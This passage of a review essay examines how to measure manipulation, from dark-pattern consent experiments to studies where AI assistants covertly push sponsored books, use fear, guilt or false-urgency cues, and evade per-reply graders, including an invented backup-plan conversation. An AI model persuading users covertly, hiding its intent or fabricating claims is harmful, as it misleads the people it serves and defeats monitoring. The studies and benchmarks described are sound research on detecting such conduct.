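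Some participants saw a plain site, while others saw one with dark patterns such as preselected options, extra steps, confusing wording or repeated requests to reconsider. The goal of keeping their data gave people some protection, but the dark patterns still led many of them to give data up. Kugler and colleagues conclude that consumers can't be relied on to protect themselves.

The assigned goal rules out a common defence of dark patterns, that people who share their data don't mind doing so, but participants may still have made little effort. They had little of their own at stake on a fake site, and someone only half trying to follow an instruction is likely to give up at an extra step. Part of the effect of obstruction may therefore come from low motivation, while confusing wording could mislead even a determined person.

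The experiment also couldn't identify a helpful design, because every assigned goal favoured privacy. If the researchers had told some participants to get the most personalised service, a design that encouraged sharing would have helped them. Assigning both goals would show whether a design helps people get what they want or pushes everyone the same way.

#### Who decides which option is better

Some experimenters decide for themselves which choice is a mistake. Graßl and colleagues presented tracking as something that could take away people's control of their data and bring them no benefit, not even more relevant adverts, so that agreeing would be the irrational choice. Farronato and colleagues instead inferred preferences from what people did on real cookie banners, and by that measure acceptance looked like the best default for users. Whether a click on "accept" counts as a mistake can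 therefore depend on whether researchers decide which choice is better or infer it from behaviour.

Neither method is reliable on its own. The experimenters might have left out some of people's reasons for agreeing, such as getting to the page sooner. Inferring preferences from behaviour is also risky if people click "accept" out of habit.

### What the other tests add

#### Disclosure

In their first experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues added a disclosure for some of the people who saw the emotional message and personalised picture. After choosing, these people read in a summary that their data had been "used to prepare this personalized offer", and they could then change their choice. The share of inconsistent choices was 0.1 percentage points lower with the disclosure among people who had time to think and 3.5 points lower among those in a hurry, but neither difference was statistically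 significant.

Most of these choices would count as free if the test were whether people keep their choice after the influence is disclosed. Yet among people who had time to think, the message and picture had raised the share of inconsistent choices from about 38 to 48 percent.

This disclosure was weak. It came after people had committed, it didn't mention that the other package suited them better, and the sentence about a personalised offer may have sounded like a benefit. A stronger test would name the tactic and its usual effect before people choose. Even then, a tactic could pass because it is harmless or because people can't resist it even when they know about it, so researchers would also need to know whether the choice was a good one.

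#### Price and quality

Someone who is weighing up an offer should be less likely to accept it if it gets worse. Price had little effect on whether people accepted an offer of identity-theft protection. That is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that they weren't thinking, because even the higher price might have seemed worth paying.

A more useful test is whether a tactic changes how well people tell a good offer from a bad one, which the threshold model can measure. On the plain screen in the opening example, 30 percent of the people who would benefit from the offer accept it, and 5 percent of the others do. If inclinations follow a bell curve, the two groups' average inclinations are 1.1 standard deviations apart. X widens the gap to 1.9, and Y narrows it to 0.5. A tactic that shifts everyone's inclination by the same amount leaves it at 1.1.

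Psychologists use the same calculation, from signal detection theory, to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It can distinguish between tactics that inform people, tactics that confuse them and tactics that only make everyone more willing to accept an offer. An experimenter could apply it without knowing anyone's preferences by randomly offering some people a good plan and others a poor one at the same price.

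A test of whether people get better at picking good plans would not detect every kind of manipulation. If a seller used fake reviews to promote only its best plans, people would pick good plans more often, but they would be relying on false information.

#### Memory, regret and felt freedom

Questions asked after a choice can reveal whether people knew what they had chosen. Some people in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment did not know they had accepted the plan, so no reason for buying it could have persuaded them. This is a good test for trick questions and unnoticed defaults, but it is of little use when a customer remembers the purchase clearly and bought because of a false claim.

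Regret takes longer to appear and depends on what the customer later learns. If Y's buyers never find out that they didn't need the plan, they may say they are as satisfied as X's buyers. Researchers can get a more reliable answer by telling buyers the relevant facts before asking, or by offering them cash to give up what they bought.

People's reports of how free they felt are the least reliable of these measures. The mild version of the identity-theft offer more than doubled acceptance but barely changed these reports. The reports are useful for finding pressure that people resent, but a seller could score well on them by making the pressure harder to notice.

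### Using mistakes as the outcome of a factorial experiment

A factorial experiment can measure mistaken choices as easily as acceptance of the offer. Suppose an experimenter gives each participant a description of the files they have to protect, pays them for choosing well, and makes the backup plan worth buying for 300 of every 1,000 participants. Tactic A is an accurate line recommending the plan to anyone with more than 50 gigabytes of files. Tactic B is a preselected option. The figures below are invented.

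| Screen | Accept, of 300 who would benefit | Accept, of 700 who would not | Choice rate | Mistaken choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 90 | 35 | 12.5% | 24.5% |
| A alone | 135 | 40 | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| B alone | 115 | 60 | 17.5% | 24.5% |
| A and B | 155 | 115 | 27.0% | 26.0% |

Used alone, A reduces mistakes and B leaves them unchanged. Together they produce more mistakes than the plain screen, possibly because customers take the filled circle to mean that the seller checked their files and found that the recommendation applies to them. Neither tactic alone would create that false belief.

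Combined, the tactics raise the acceptance rate by 4.5 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. The overall rate doesn't show that this excess comes from people who would not benefit from the plan. Adding the separate effects predicts 65 acceptances in that group, but 115 accepted. Among people who would benefit, the same method predicts 160 acceptances, close to the actual 155.

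Analysing the two groups separately also takes fewer participants. Overall, the combination produces mistakes 26 percent of the time, against 24.5 percent for the plain screen, and confirming that difference would take about 13,000 people per screen. Among people who don't need the plan, acceptance rises from 5 to 16 percent, and detecting that rise would take only about 110 of them per screen. Testing the 5.5-point interaction in mistakes would take about 1,900 people on each of the four screens.

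The four versions also provide the baselines that Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar suggest for designs with several dark patterns. Researchers can remove one pattern at a time to see what it contributes, or remove all of them to measure the effect of the whole design. Removing B cuts mistakes from 26 to 20.5 percent when A is present but makes no difference when A is absent, so testing its removal only from the full design would give a misleading picture of what B does on its own.

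Assigning needs to participants makes the experiment less realistic, since someone protecting imaginary files may read less carefully than someone protecting their own. The experiment also can't detect tactics that work by changing what people want. Before publishing a real sign-up page, a company could instead ask a sample of customers about their files and budget, then compare their answers with what they buy. It would have to ask some of them only after they had chosen, to check that the questions didn't change their decisions.

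Follow-up questions could then connect the mistakes to the accounts of manipulation. Asking people whether they noticed the preselected option tests for hidden influence, and asking what they thought the filled circle meant tests for a false belief. Customers' answers can't establish whether the seller was careless about their reasons, so that test needs evidence of how the seller chose the combination of tactics, such as what it did when a clearer version sold less.

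## Experiments in which people deal with an AI assistant

An AI assistant writes new text for each person, so an experimenter can tell it which tactics to use but can't be sure it will use exactly those. Two large experiments from 2026 avoided this problem by giving the assistant a goal and measuring the effect of whatever mixture of tactics it used.

### Assistants that carry advertising

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. They appear below the answer with a "sponsored" label, and OpenAI's principles for them include keeping answers independent of advertisers, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns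 and the adverts were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also testing adverts that appear while the model prepares its reply.

Google's adverts are closer to the assistant's own advice. Mint's *Google wants you to chat with ads now* (2026) describes plans for Google's Gemini model to write custom explanations of why an advertised product may suit the searcher, and to include labelled adverts in its lists of recommendations. In late October, Google announced that it would extend to other countries the adverts in AI Mode, its conversational search (Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*).

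A company can remove an advert below an answer without changing the answer, but it is harder to remove a promotion that the model writes into its recommendations.

### A bookshop with sponsored titles

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared placement with persuasion among 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it after the study. One group used an ordinary search page. The other four groups talked to an assistant that showed five books at a time and ran on one of five leading models of the time: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2.

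A computer picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so without any promotion, about 20 percent of people would have chosen one of them, however carefully they chose.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat, sponsored book shown first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
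| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Each person's score is the share of the books they named as favoured that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores.

Replacing the search page with a neutral chat made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books. Instructing the assistant to persuade raised that share by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral chat, with a 95 percent interval from about 28 to 41. This is a net shift of nearly half of the people who would otherwise have picked a book that wasn't sponsored.

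These two groups also differed in who wrote the book descriptions. The neutral chat showed the catalogue's text, while the persuasive assistants wrote their own. Nobody saw descriptions written by an assistant with no reason to favour any book. This probably explains little of the gap, because even-handed descriptions shouldn't favour books that a computer picked at random.

The researchers told the models to nudge people strongly and not to be afraid of being explicit. Even so, much of what the models wrote would pass for ordinary bookselling, such as warm praise for one title and a small reservation about another. More than three-quarters of people said they noticed no bias.

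#### Labels and concealment

The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1, so the labels may have protected about one person in eight or nobody. The comparison is also weakened by timing. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and hidden versions in February, two to three weeks after the other three, so people were not randomly assigned between the original persuasive version and the later ones.

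Models instructed to hide their intent persuaded fewer people, but the instructions required them both to be subtle and to make all five descriptions similar in length. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others under open persuasion and 29 words longer under hidden persuasion. Some of the 20.5-point drop in sponsored choices may therefore come from the length rule rather than from subtlety.

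The detection figures probably understate what people noticed. The survey question was whether the recommendations were biased, and only 39.9 percent of the labelled group said yes, although every sponsored book carried a label. Many of the others presumably saw the labels but did not think of advertising as bias. The figures are more useful for comparing groups. In the hidden group, 14.6 percent reported bias, barely more than in the two groups where books were promoted only by giving them a better position.

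Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, but with only about 80 people per model in each version, they could have missed large ones. Under open persuasion, 47.6 percent of people who used GPT-5.2 chose a sponsored book, compared with 67.9 percent of those who used Claude Opus 4.5.

### What the assistants wrote

The models chose their own tactics. To find out which ones they used, the researchers drew up a list of eleven "strategies", six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. Three newer AI models then coded every description, and a strategy counted only if all three found it. On a test set of 75 descriptions, the results closely matched those of human coders.

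Under open persuasion, the assistants praised sponsored books in superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often than unsponsored books. They tied sponsored books to the user's tastes 65 points more often and cited popularity as a reason to read them 33 points more often. They added caveats to unsponsored books 55 points more often and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often.

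The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, to examine the 20.5-point gap between open and hidden persuasion. They first measured how much the hiding instruction changed the use of each strategy. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each strategy was associated with choosing a sponsored book, holding the others constant. Multiplying the two figures gives the part of the gap attributed to that strategy.

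For flat descriptions, the difference in use shrank by 34 points, from 42 to 8. In the regression, full use of this strategy is associated with an 18.9-point higher chance of a sponsored choice, so the change corresponds to about 6.4 points (0.34 × 18.9). The same calculation gives about 3.8 points for personalisation and 3.6 for caveats. The other eight strategies slightly offset these, leaving a total of 11.8 points, or 57 percent of the gap.

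| Strategy | What the assistant did | Associated change in sponsored choices (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Active hedging | Added caveats or warnings to other books | 21 points (11 to 31) |
| Understated description | Described other books flatly | 19 (8 to 30) |
| Personalisation | Tied the sponsored book to the user's tastes | 12 (4 to 20) |
| Sponsorship legitimisation | Presented sponsorship as a sign of quality | 5 (−14 to 25) |
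| Embellishment | Made plausible claims of acclaim that nobody could check | 4 (−4 to 12) |
| Social proof | Used popularity as a reason to read | −3 (−11 to 6) |
| Negative embellishment | Made uncheckable claims that readers disliked other books | −3 (−31 to 25) |
| Positive amplification | Used superlatives or emotional language | −8 (−22 to 7) |
| Hard fabrication | Made false claims in the book's favour | −16 (−42 to 10) |
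| Negative contrast | Compared other books unfavourably with one in the list | −29 (−65 to 7) |
| Negative fabrication | Made false claims against other books | 145 (−185 to 475) |

The last figure is impossible, since a probability can't rise by 145 percentage points. The strategy almost never appears in the data, so the regression can't estimate its effect reliably.

#### Why these are not the effects of single tactics

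The main problem is that how well a book matches the request can affect both what the assistant writes and what the person chooses. Suppose someone asks for a spy novel, and the sponsored book is the only spy novel of the five. The assistant can truthfully write that it suits the request and that the others may not, which the coders will record as personalisation and hedging. The person would probably have chosen that book anyway. If the sponsored book is a cookery memoir, the assistant can truthfully say less in its favour, and the person picks something else. Over many conversations, personalisation and hedging would be correlated with sponsored choices even if they had never changed anybody's mind.

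Random sponsorship doesn't solve this, because it makes the average match between book and request equal between groups, while the regression compares conversations within a group. The regression adjusts for the assistant's version and underlying model, but not for that match. The search system had already ranked books by their similarity to each request, so adjusting for the similarity score would be a useful first check.

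The models praised nearly every sponsored book, so there were few conversations without praise to compare, and the regression could miss even a large effect. The evidence therefore doesn't support Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the models persuade more by disparaging the alternatives than by promoting sponsored books. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that the coefficients are associations.

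Even if every coefficient measured a causal effect, the analysis would not show how the tactics combine. Like economics models that leave out interactions, the regression assigns each strategy a fixed number of points, whatever else the assistant wrote. For example, a caveat about a rival book might matter only when the assistant warmly praises the sponsored book, but the regression would attribute the whole effect to the caveat.

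### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| Version | Kept the book before | Kept the book after | Keepers who switched to cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 of 133 |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 of 122 |
| Open persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 of 152 |
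| Persuasion with labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 of 155 |
| Hidden persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 of 154 |

The differences between groups in the first column are not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people were genuinely convinced, reasoning that those who had merely given in would have readily swapped the book for cash.

But the test compares the book with a dollar, not with the book that the person would otherwise have chosen. It therefore detects a loss only if the person values the other book at more than $1 and this one at less. Suppose a reader would value a thriller at $6, and the assistant talks her into a memoir that she values at $3. She has lost $3 of value but still keeps the memoir, because it is worth more to her than $1. The test also misses the loss when a reader's favourite is worth 80 cents to him and he ends up with a book worth 10 cents, because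 he would take the dollar either way.

The claims that persuade a person to choose a book can also raise how much they think it is worth. If an assistant invents an award for the book, someone who believes it will be more willing to turn down the dollar.

Learning about the sponsorship removed some of this effect. Keep rates in the persuasion groups fell by about 5 points, which means that roughly one in six people who had kept a book gave it up. Some of the people who had kept a book may never have chosen a sponsored one, so the proportion could be higher among those who had. But keep rates also fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, where the assistant had not promoted any book. The extra fall in the persuasion groups could be chance, and some people may have been reacting to the news that they had been in a study of manipulation.

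The random choice of sponsored books is better evidence that persuasion left people worse off. When the assistant was neutral, about three-quarters of people preferred a book that wasn't sponsored. The persuasive assistant moved 34% of people to a sponsored book. Unless its descriptions told them something useful that the catalogue left out, most of them gave up a book they would have liked better. The loss was probably small, because the system had picked all the books from lists of readers' favourites for their similarity to the request.

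A small change to the experiment would directly measure whether persuasion led people away from what they wanted. After revealing the sponsorship, the researchers could show the plain catalogue descriptions again and offer each participant a free swap for any other book they had seen. More swaps in the persuasion groups than in the neutral chat would mean that it had. Nobody can now check who enjoyed their book, because logistical problems forced the researchers to pay participants the book's price instead of sending it.

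### Told to manipulate, or only given a goal

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how far it changed what people believed or did (efficacy).

Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two invented food supplements. Some exchanged at least five messages with a model that secretly argued for one side. In one version, the model had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, or "cues". In the other, it had only the goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A comparison group instead turned over six cards with one-sided points.

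The eight cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning another group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. An AI judge checked only the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of responses from the model instructed to use them and in 8.8 percent of responses from the model given only a goal.

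| Outcome | Told to use cues | Given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated part of their bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** strengthened their view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
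| Invested their bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** strengthened their view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Gave up money for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The rates for strengthening a view cover people who were neutral or already leaned the model's way, and those for switching sides cover people who leaned the other way.

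In the policy experiments, the instruction to use cues more than tripled their frequency but raised the four outcomes by only 0.1 to 3.4 points, none of them significantly. Across all three subjects, the two versions of the model differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes. The lack of a significant difference on the other nine doesn't prove that the versions were equally effective. For switching sides on policy, the interval runs from about 3 points lower with the instruction to 9 points higher. All twelve rates were higher with the instruction, though only barely for donations, which suggests a small general advantage.

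The clearest gap was in health, where 55 percent switched sides with the cue instruction and 41 percent without it. The cues themselves may not explain this gap, because participants in the health experiments also rated the model with the cue instruction as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8) and more helpful. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safeguards on health topics made the model follow its instructions closely and therefore duller to talk to. Telling it to use cues may have made its manner less rigid in general.

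Outcomes for Indian participants also differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. A combination of tactics that works well on users in one country may have little effect in another, even with the same model and instructions.

### Why counting cues does not measure their combined effect

The main propensity figure is the share of responses with at least one manipulative cue, so a response with four cues counts the same as a response with one. Suppose one assistant makes a mild appeal to guilt in 30 of every 100 responses, while another combines false urgency, pressure to conform and doubt about other sources in 10 of every 100. The second assistant may change more minds even though its propensity is a third of the first's.

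The count also gives every cue the same weight. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while maligning others and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. None of the cues was significantly correlated with what people did. Appeals to fear and guilt may have put people off, or the model may have used them because people were already resisting.

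The eight cues leave out other tactics, including the two with the strongest associations in the bookshop, which were caveats about rival books and flat descriptions of them. An assistant could use these two tactics to steer most of its customers and still have a cue count near zero.

The cue counts are uncertain. The AI judge was right 94.8 percent of the time on examples with clear answers. But on a harder set it matched human coders only 57.3 percent of the time, and experts barely agreed with either the judge or ordinary coders. Such errors would weaken the measured link between cues and outcomes even if the true link were strong.

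Combinations of cues may still be harmful despite this weak link. Both versions of the model argued for one side, chose which facts to mention and answered objections, so even the version with only a goal used persuasion. In finance, that version got 62 percent of people to switch sides, compared with 35 percent for the cards. Comparing the two versions therefore shows only what the extra cues added to an already persuasive conversation. If some cues put people off while others won them over, the total effect could be small even if one pair of cues had a large effect. Cues can also do process harm without changing anyone's mind.

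King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind uses these evaluations to test its own models, and cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting may not predict behaviour outside it.

### Facts, personalisation and mixed strategies

Research on political persuasion suggests that AI models persuade people largely through facts. According to the review by Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of factual content in a model's responses mattered more than personalisation or the size of the model. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI models persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

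These results suggest another reason why adding cues might do little to make a message more persuasive. If a model drops two facts to make room for an appeal to guilt, losing the facts may offset the effect of the appeal. An experimenter who recorded only the cues would then underestimate that effect.

The evidence on personalisation conflicts. Matz and colleagues (2024) found messages that matched a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the researchers meant different things by "personalisation". In the bookshop experiment, it meant linking a book to what the user had just said, as a good bookseller does.

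The earlier petition experiment comes closest to testing combinations. In it, a model free to mix seven techniques did about as well as models that relied mainly on one. But the experimenters did not test each technique with and without the others, so the results don't show whether any two of them strengthened or weakened each other's effect.

### A factorial experiment for an assistant

An experimenter could fill this gap with an assistant that helps people choose a backup plan. In tactic A, the assistant cites the paid plan's popularity as a reason to buy it. In tactic B, it adds caveats when describing the free alternative, which would test whether the strongest association from the bookshop is causal. The experimenter would randomly assign each person to an assistant that uses neither tactic, only A, only B, or both.

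All four versions of the assistant must state the same facts: the price, the storage limits of both options and the share of customers who buy the plan. Each version says that 62 percent of customers buy the plan, and those with tactic A add that the person can't go far wrong by joining them. Salvi and colleagues' coders similarly distinguished reporting a book's rating from using it as a reason to read the book. Tactic B adds only discouraging language, such as a remark that the free option "can feel limiting", and no new information about its limits.

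The experiment should measure mistaken choices and count wrong purchases and wrong refusals separately. As in the earlier backup-plan design, participants would earn money for choosing well, and only some of them would need the plan. After explaining the tactics, the experimenter could also let everyone change their choice for free.

#### Checking that the tactics appeared

Coders who don't know which instructions the assistant had should check every conversation for both tactics, because instructions don't reliably determine whether the assistant uses a tactic. In the policy conversations, most responses contained no cue even when the model was instructed to use them, and some contained cues without such instructions.

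Unreliable switching weakens an estimated interaction more than it weakens a main effect. Let c be the share of conversations that contain a tactic when it is switched on, minus the share that contain it when it is off. If the two tactics appear independently and their effects are otherwise constant, then

measured main effect = c × true effect

measured interaction = c(A) × c(B) × true interaction

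Suppose each tactic appears in 85 percent of conversations when on and 15 percent when off, so c is 0.7. The experiment then recovers 70 percent of a main effect but only 49 percent of the interaction. The earlier hypothetical test of the backup screen needed about 1,900 people per version to measure a 5.5-point interaction in mistakes. With c at 0.7, it would need about 7,900 per version. With c at 0.9, it would need about 2,900 per version, or 11,600 in all, slightly more than DeepMind's total.

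The main analysis should compare people by the version they were randomly assigned, and it should keep the conversations in which an intended tactic failed to appear. A model may leave out the popularity argument when a user has already said that other people's choices don't interest them, so discarding those conversations would remove the most resistant people from some versions and not from others.

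#### When the model changes its other wording

The hardest problem is changing one tactic without changing the rest of a language model's reply. When Salvi and colleagues told the models to hide their intent, the models changed their personalisation, caveats and description length together. An assistant told to argue from popularity may also become warmer, write more or explain less. The experiment would then measure the effect of the whole instruction, including any such changes.

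Side effects like these can also create a false interaction. An assistant that has to fit two tactics into a reply of the usual length may shorten both or leave out an explanation, much as Kaptein and Duplinsky had to fit three appeals into one search advert. The combined effect would then be smaller than the two separate effects added together, even though the tactics had not interfered with each other.

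One remedy is to hold most of the text constant. The assistant first talks to everyone in the same neutral way and drafts a neutral recommendation. Software then adds a prepared sentence for each tactic that is switched on and a neutral sentence of similar length for each one that is off. The person chooses straight after reading this message, so the assistant cannot adapt to their reply. This makes the experiment less realistic, because the added sentences fit each conversation less well and real assistants can keep persuading over many turns.

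Fixed text measures the effect of the tactics, while letting the model write freely measures the effect of instructions a company might really give. The experimenter could assign half of the participants to each method and compare the results. If A and B reinforce each other only when the model writes freely, the wording around them is part of the cause, and an assistant that used neither sentence might steer people just as well.

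## Automated tests of AI models

Testing one pair of tactics on people who talk to an assistant can take more than 10,000 participants. Researchers can instead run tests without human participants, either by having one AI model grade another's replies for manipulative tactics or by sending an AI agent shopping in a person's place and recording what it buys. Both methods help to find combinations worth testing, but neither shows how a combination affects people.

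### Grading one reply at a time

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested fourteen language models on 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of behaviour they class as dark patterns. They wrote some of the prompts by hand and generated the rest with language models. Each model answered every prompt once. Three of the fourteen (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also graded all the answers, marking yes or no for each kind of behaviour.

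| Category | What the graders looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or misleading content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the model's own maker or its products | 29% |
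| Sycophancy | Untruthfully reinforcing what the user believes | 13% |

The average across categories was 48 percent, and individual models ranged from 30 to 61 percent. The prompts invited these behaviours. A prompt testing for user retention, for example, might ask a chatbot to be a friend after a bad day. Ordinary users would therefore probably encounter the behaviours less often. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the percentages.

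The graders were much more reliable on some categories than others. They agreed with human coders almost perfectly on harmful generation. On sycophancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human coders 89 percent of the time, but mostly because both usually answered no. They agreed on only a fifth of the replies that either labelled sycophantic. The graders also marked their own answers and those of related models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was more lenient towards Gemini models on brand bias than the other two graders were.

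*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested five of DarkBench's six categories in live conversations. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an assistant that used dark patterns at set points. They could flag any reply they found manipulative, but 80 percent of them never flagged a reply that contained a dark pattern. Participants flagged sycophancy, the rarest behaviour in DarkBench, 4 percent of the time and followed the recommendations that came with it 77 percent of the time.

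Nobody in the experiment talked to an assistant without dark patterns, so the 77 percent figure doesn't measure the effect of sycophancy. Many people might have followed the same advice from a neutral assistant. The experiment did randomise warnings, and brief warnings shown at the moment of a dark pattern reduced compliance from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. People who saw these warnings did not flag significantly more replies, so asking people what they noticed would not have revealed the benefit.

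### A conversation that passes reply by reply

In an invented conversation, a customer tells an assistant that she has 3 gigabytes of photographs of her late father and wants to keep them safe. The assistant replies that such photographs can't be replaced and that a backup is a good idea. She asks what other people do, and it answers that 62 percent of customers buy the paid plan. She asks about the free plan, and it says the limit is 5 gigabytes, which some customers outgrow. When she asks how to sign up, it mentions that a discount on the paid plan ends on Friday and gives her the link, and she buys the paid plan.

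Every statement is true, and every reply answers her question. A grader that sees one reply at a time and checks it for appeals to fear, pressure to conform, disparagement of the alternative and false urgency could reasonably find none. But her photographs would have fitted in the free plan. She gave their size in her first message, and the assistant gave the plan's limit two replies later but never compared the two. By then she had read that the photographs were irreplaceable and that most customers pay, so a remark about outgrowing the free plan could easily sound like a warning about her own files.

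A stricter grader would not solve the problem. Suppose the assistant had given the same four replies but also told the customer that her photographs would fit in the free plan. A grader strict enough to fail the first conversation for its mild tactics would fail this one too, even though she would now have the fact she needs.

To tell the two apart, a grader needs the whole transcript, including the customer's side, and accurate information about both plans. It can then check whether the customer had the relevant facts when she chose. To score combinations, it also has to record which tactics she encountered before choosing, and in what order. The hardest part is deciding how much weight to give each combination. Those weights have to come from experiments in which people make choices, because counts of manipulative cues have so far been only weakly linked to what people do.

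*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It tested 13 models as assistants in 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four turns, an AI judge scored the whole dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as false urgency, faked authority and emotional blackmail. The judge also read the assistant's private reasoning, which might reveal an aim that no single reply makes obvious. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine models.

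Obfuscation was most common in early turns, fabrication and faked authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail near the end. A grader that saw one reply at a time would seldom see these strategies together.

However, the total score assumes that strategies add up. A dialogue with two strategies at 5 points each gets the same total as one with a single strategy at 10, even if the two strengthen or weaken each other. Yue and colleagues also measured how strongly each pair of strategies in the same dialogue was linked to a loss of resistance in the simulated user. The most harmful pairs were mostly rare, and the researchers suggest that a pair's harm depends on whether it contains a strategy that is harmful by itself. They did not compare each pair with each of its strategies alone, so their analysis can't show whether any strategies reinforce each other. For example, a pair that includes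 emotional blackmail could look harmful even if the other strategy had no effect.

The total score had a correlation of −0.89 with the simulated user's resistance, but this is not strong evidence that the score captures real influence. The calculation used 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual dialogues. The AI judge apparently scored both manipulation and resistance from the same transcripts, so it might have given some dialogues low resistance scores just because it had rated them as manipulative. GPT-4o played the user, so the correlation does not show how the score relates to people's resistance.

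### Nudges in an AI agent's shop

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to operate a browser, for instance to find and buy a water bottle. Experimenters can run one on the same page thousands of times, which makes very large factorial experiments practical. The seven common tactics form 128 combinations. With 500 runs of each combination, or 64,000 in all, an experimenter could measure the average interaction between any two tactics to within about 1.5 percentage points.

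That figure assumes that the runs are independent. Running one model repeatedly on one page gives a precise estimate only for that model and page, and the extra runs add little if the model nearly always makes the same choice. Spreading the runs over many products, wordings and models is better.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 runs with 17 models. In the main experiment, an agent opened the pages of two similar products and put the one it judged better in its basket. The researchers added one of ten messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", to one of the pages. Two messages appealed to authority, two to popularity and two to scarcity, while two offered incentives and two were discouraging. An endorsement from the review site Wirecutter had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller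 claim. A free second item is a real benefit, so choosing the product with that offer was not necessarily a mistake.

The experiment tested each message with 50 pairs of products, placing it on one product in some runs and on the other in the rest, but never showed an agent two messages at once. Its 80,000 runs therefore can't show whether appeals to authority and popularity reinforce each other.

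The experiment shows that a nudge's effect depends on how else the products differ. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, in how often the agent chose the product with the message. The last two columns use the same pairs of products.

| Chooser | Ratings and prices differ | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
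| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

Making the prices equal more than doubled the nudge's effect on GPT-5. The threshold model would predict this, because a clear price difference keeps the agent far from the point where it would switch.

Cherep and colleagues write that the agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. But in their own results with the original products, nudges affected eight models more than they affected people (9.9 points) and nine models less. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 people, who made 50 choices each.

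### Several dark patterns at once

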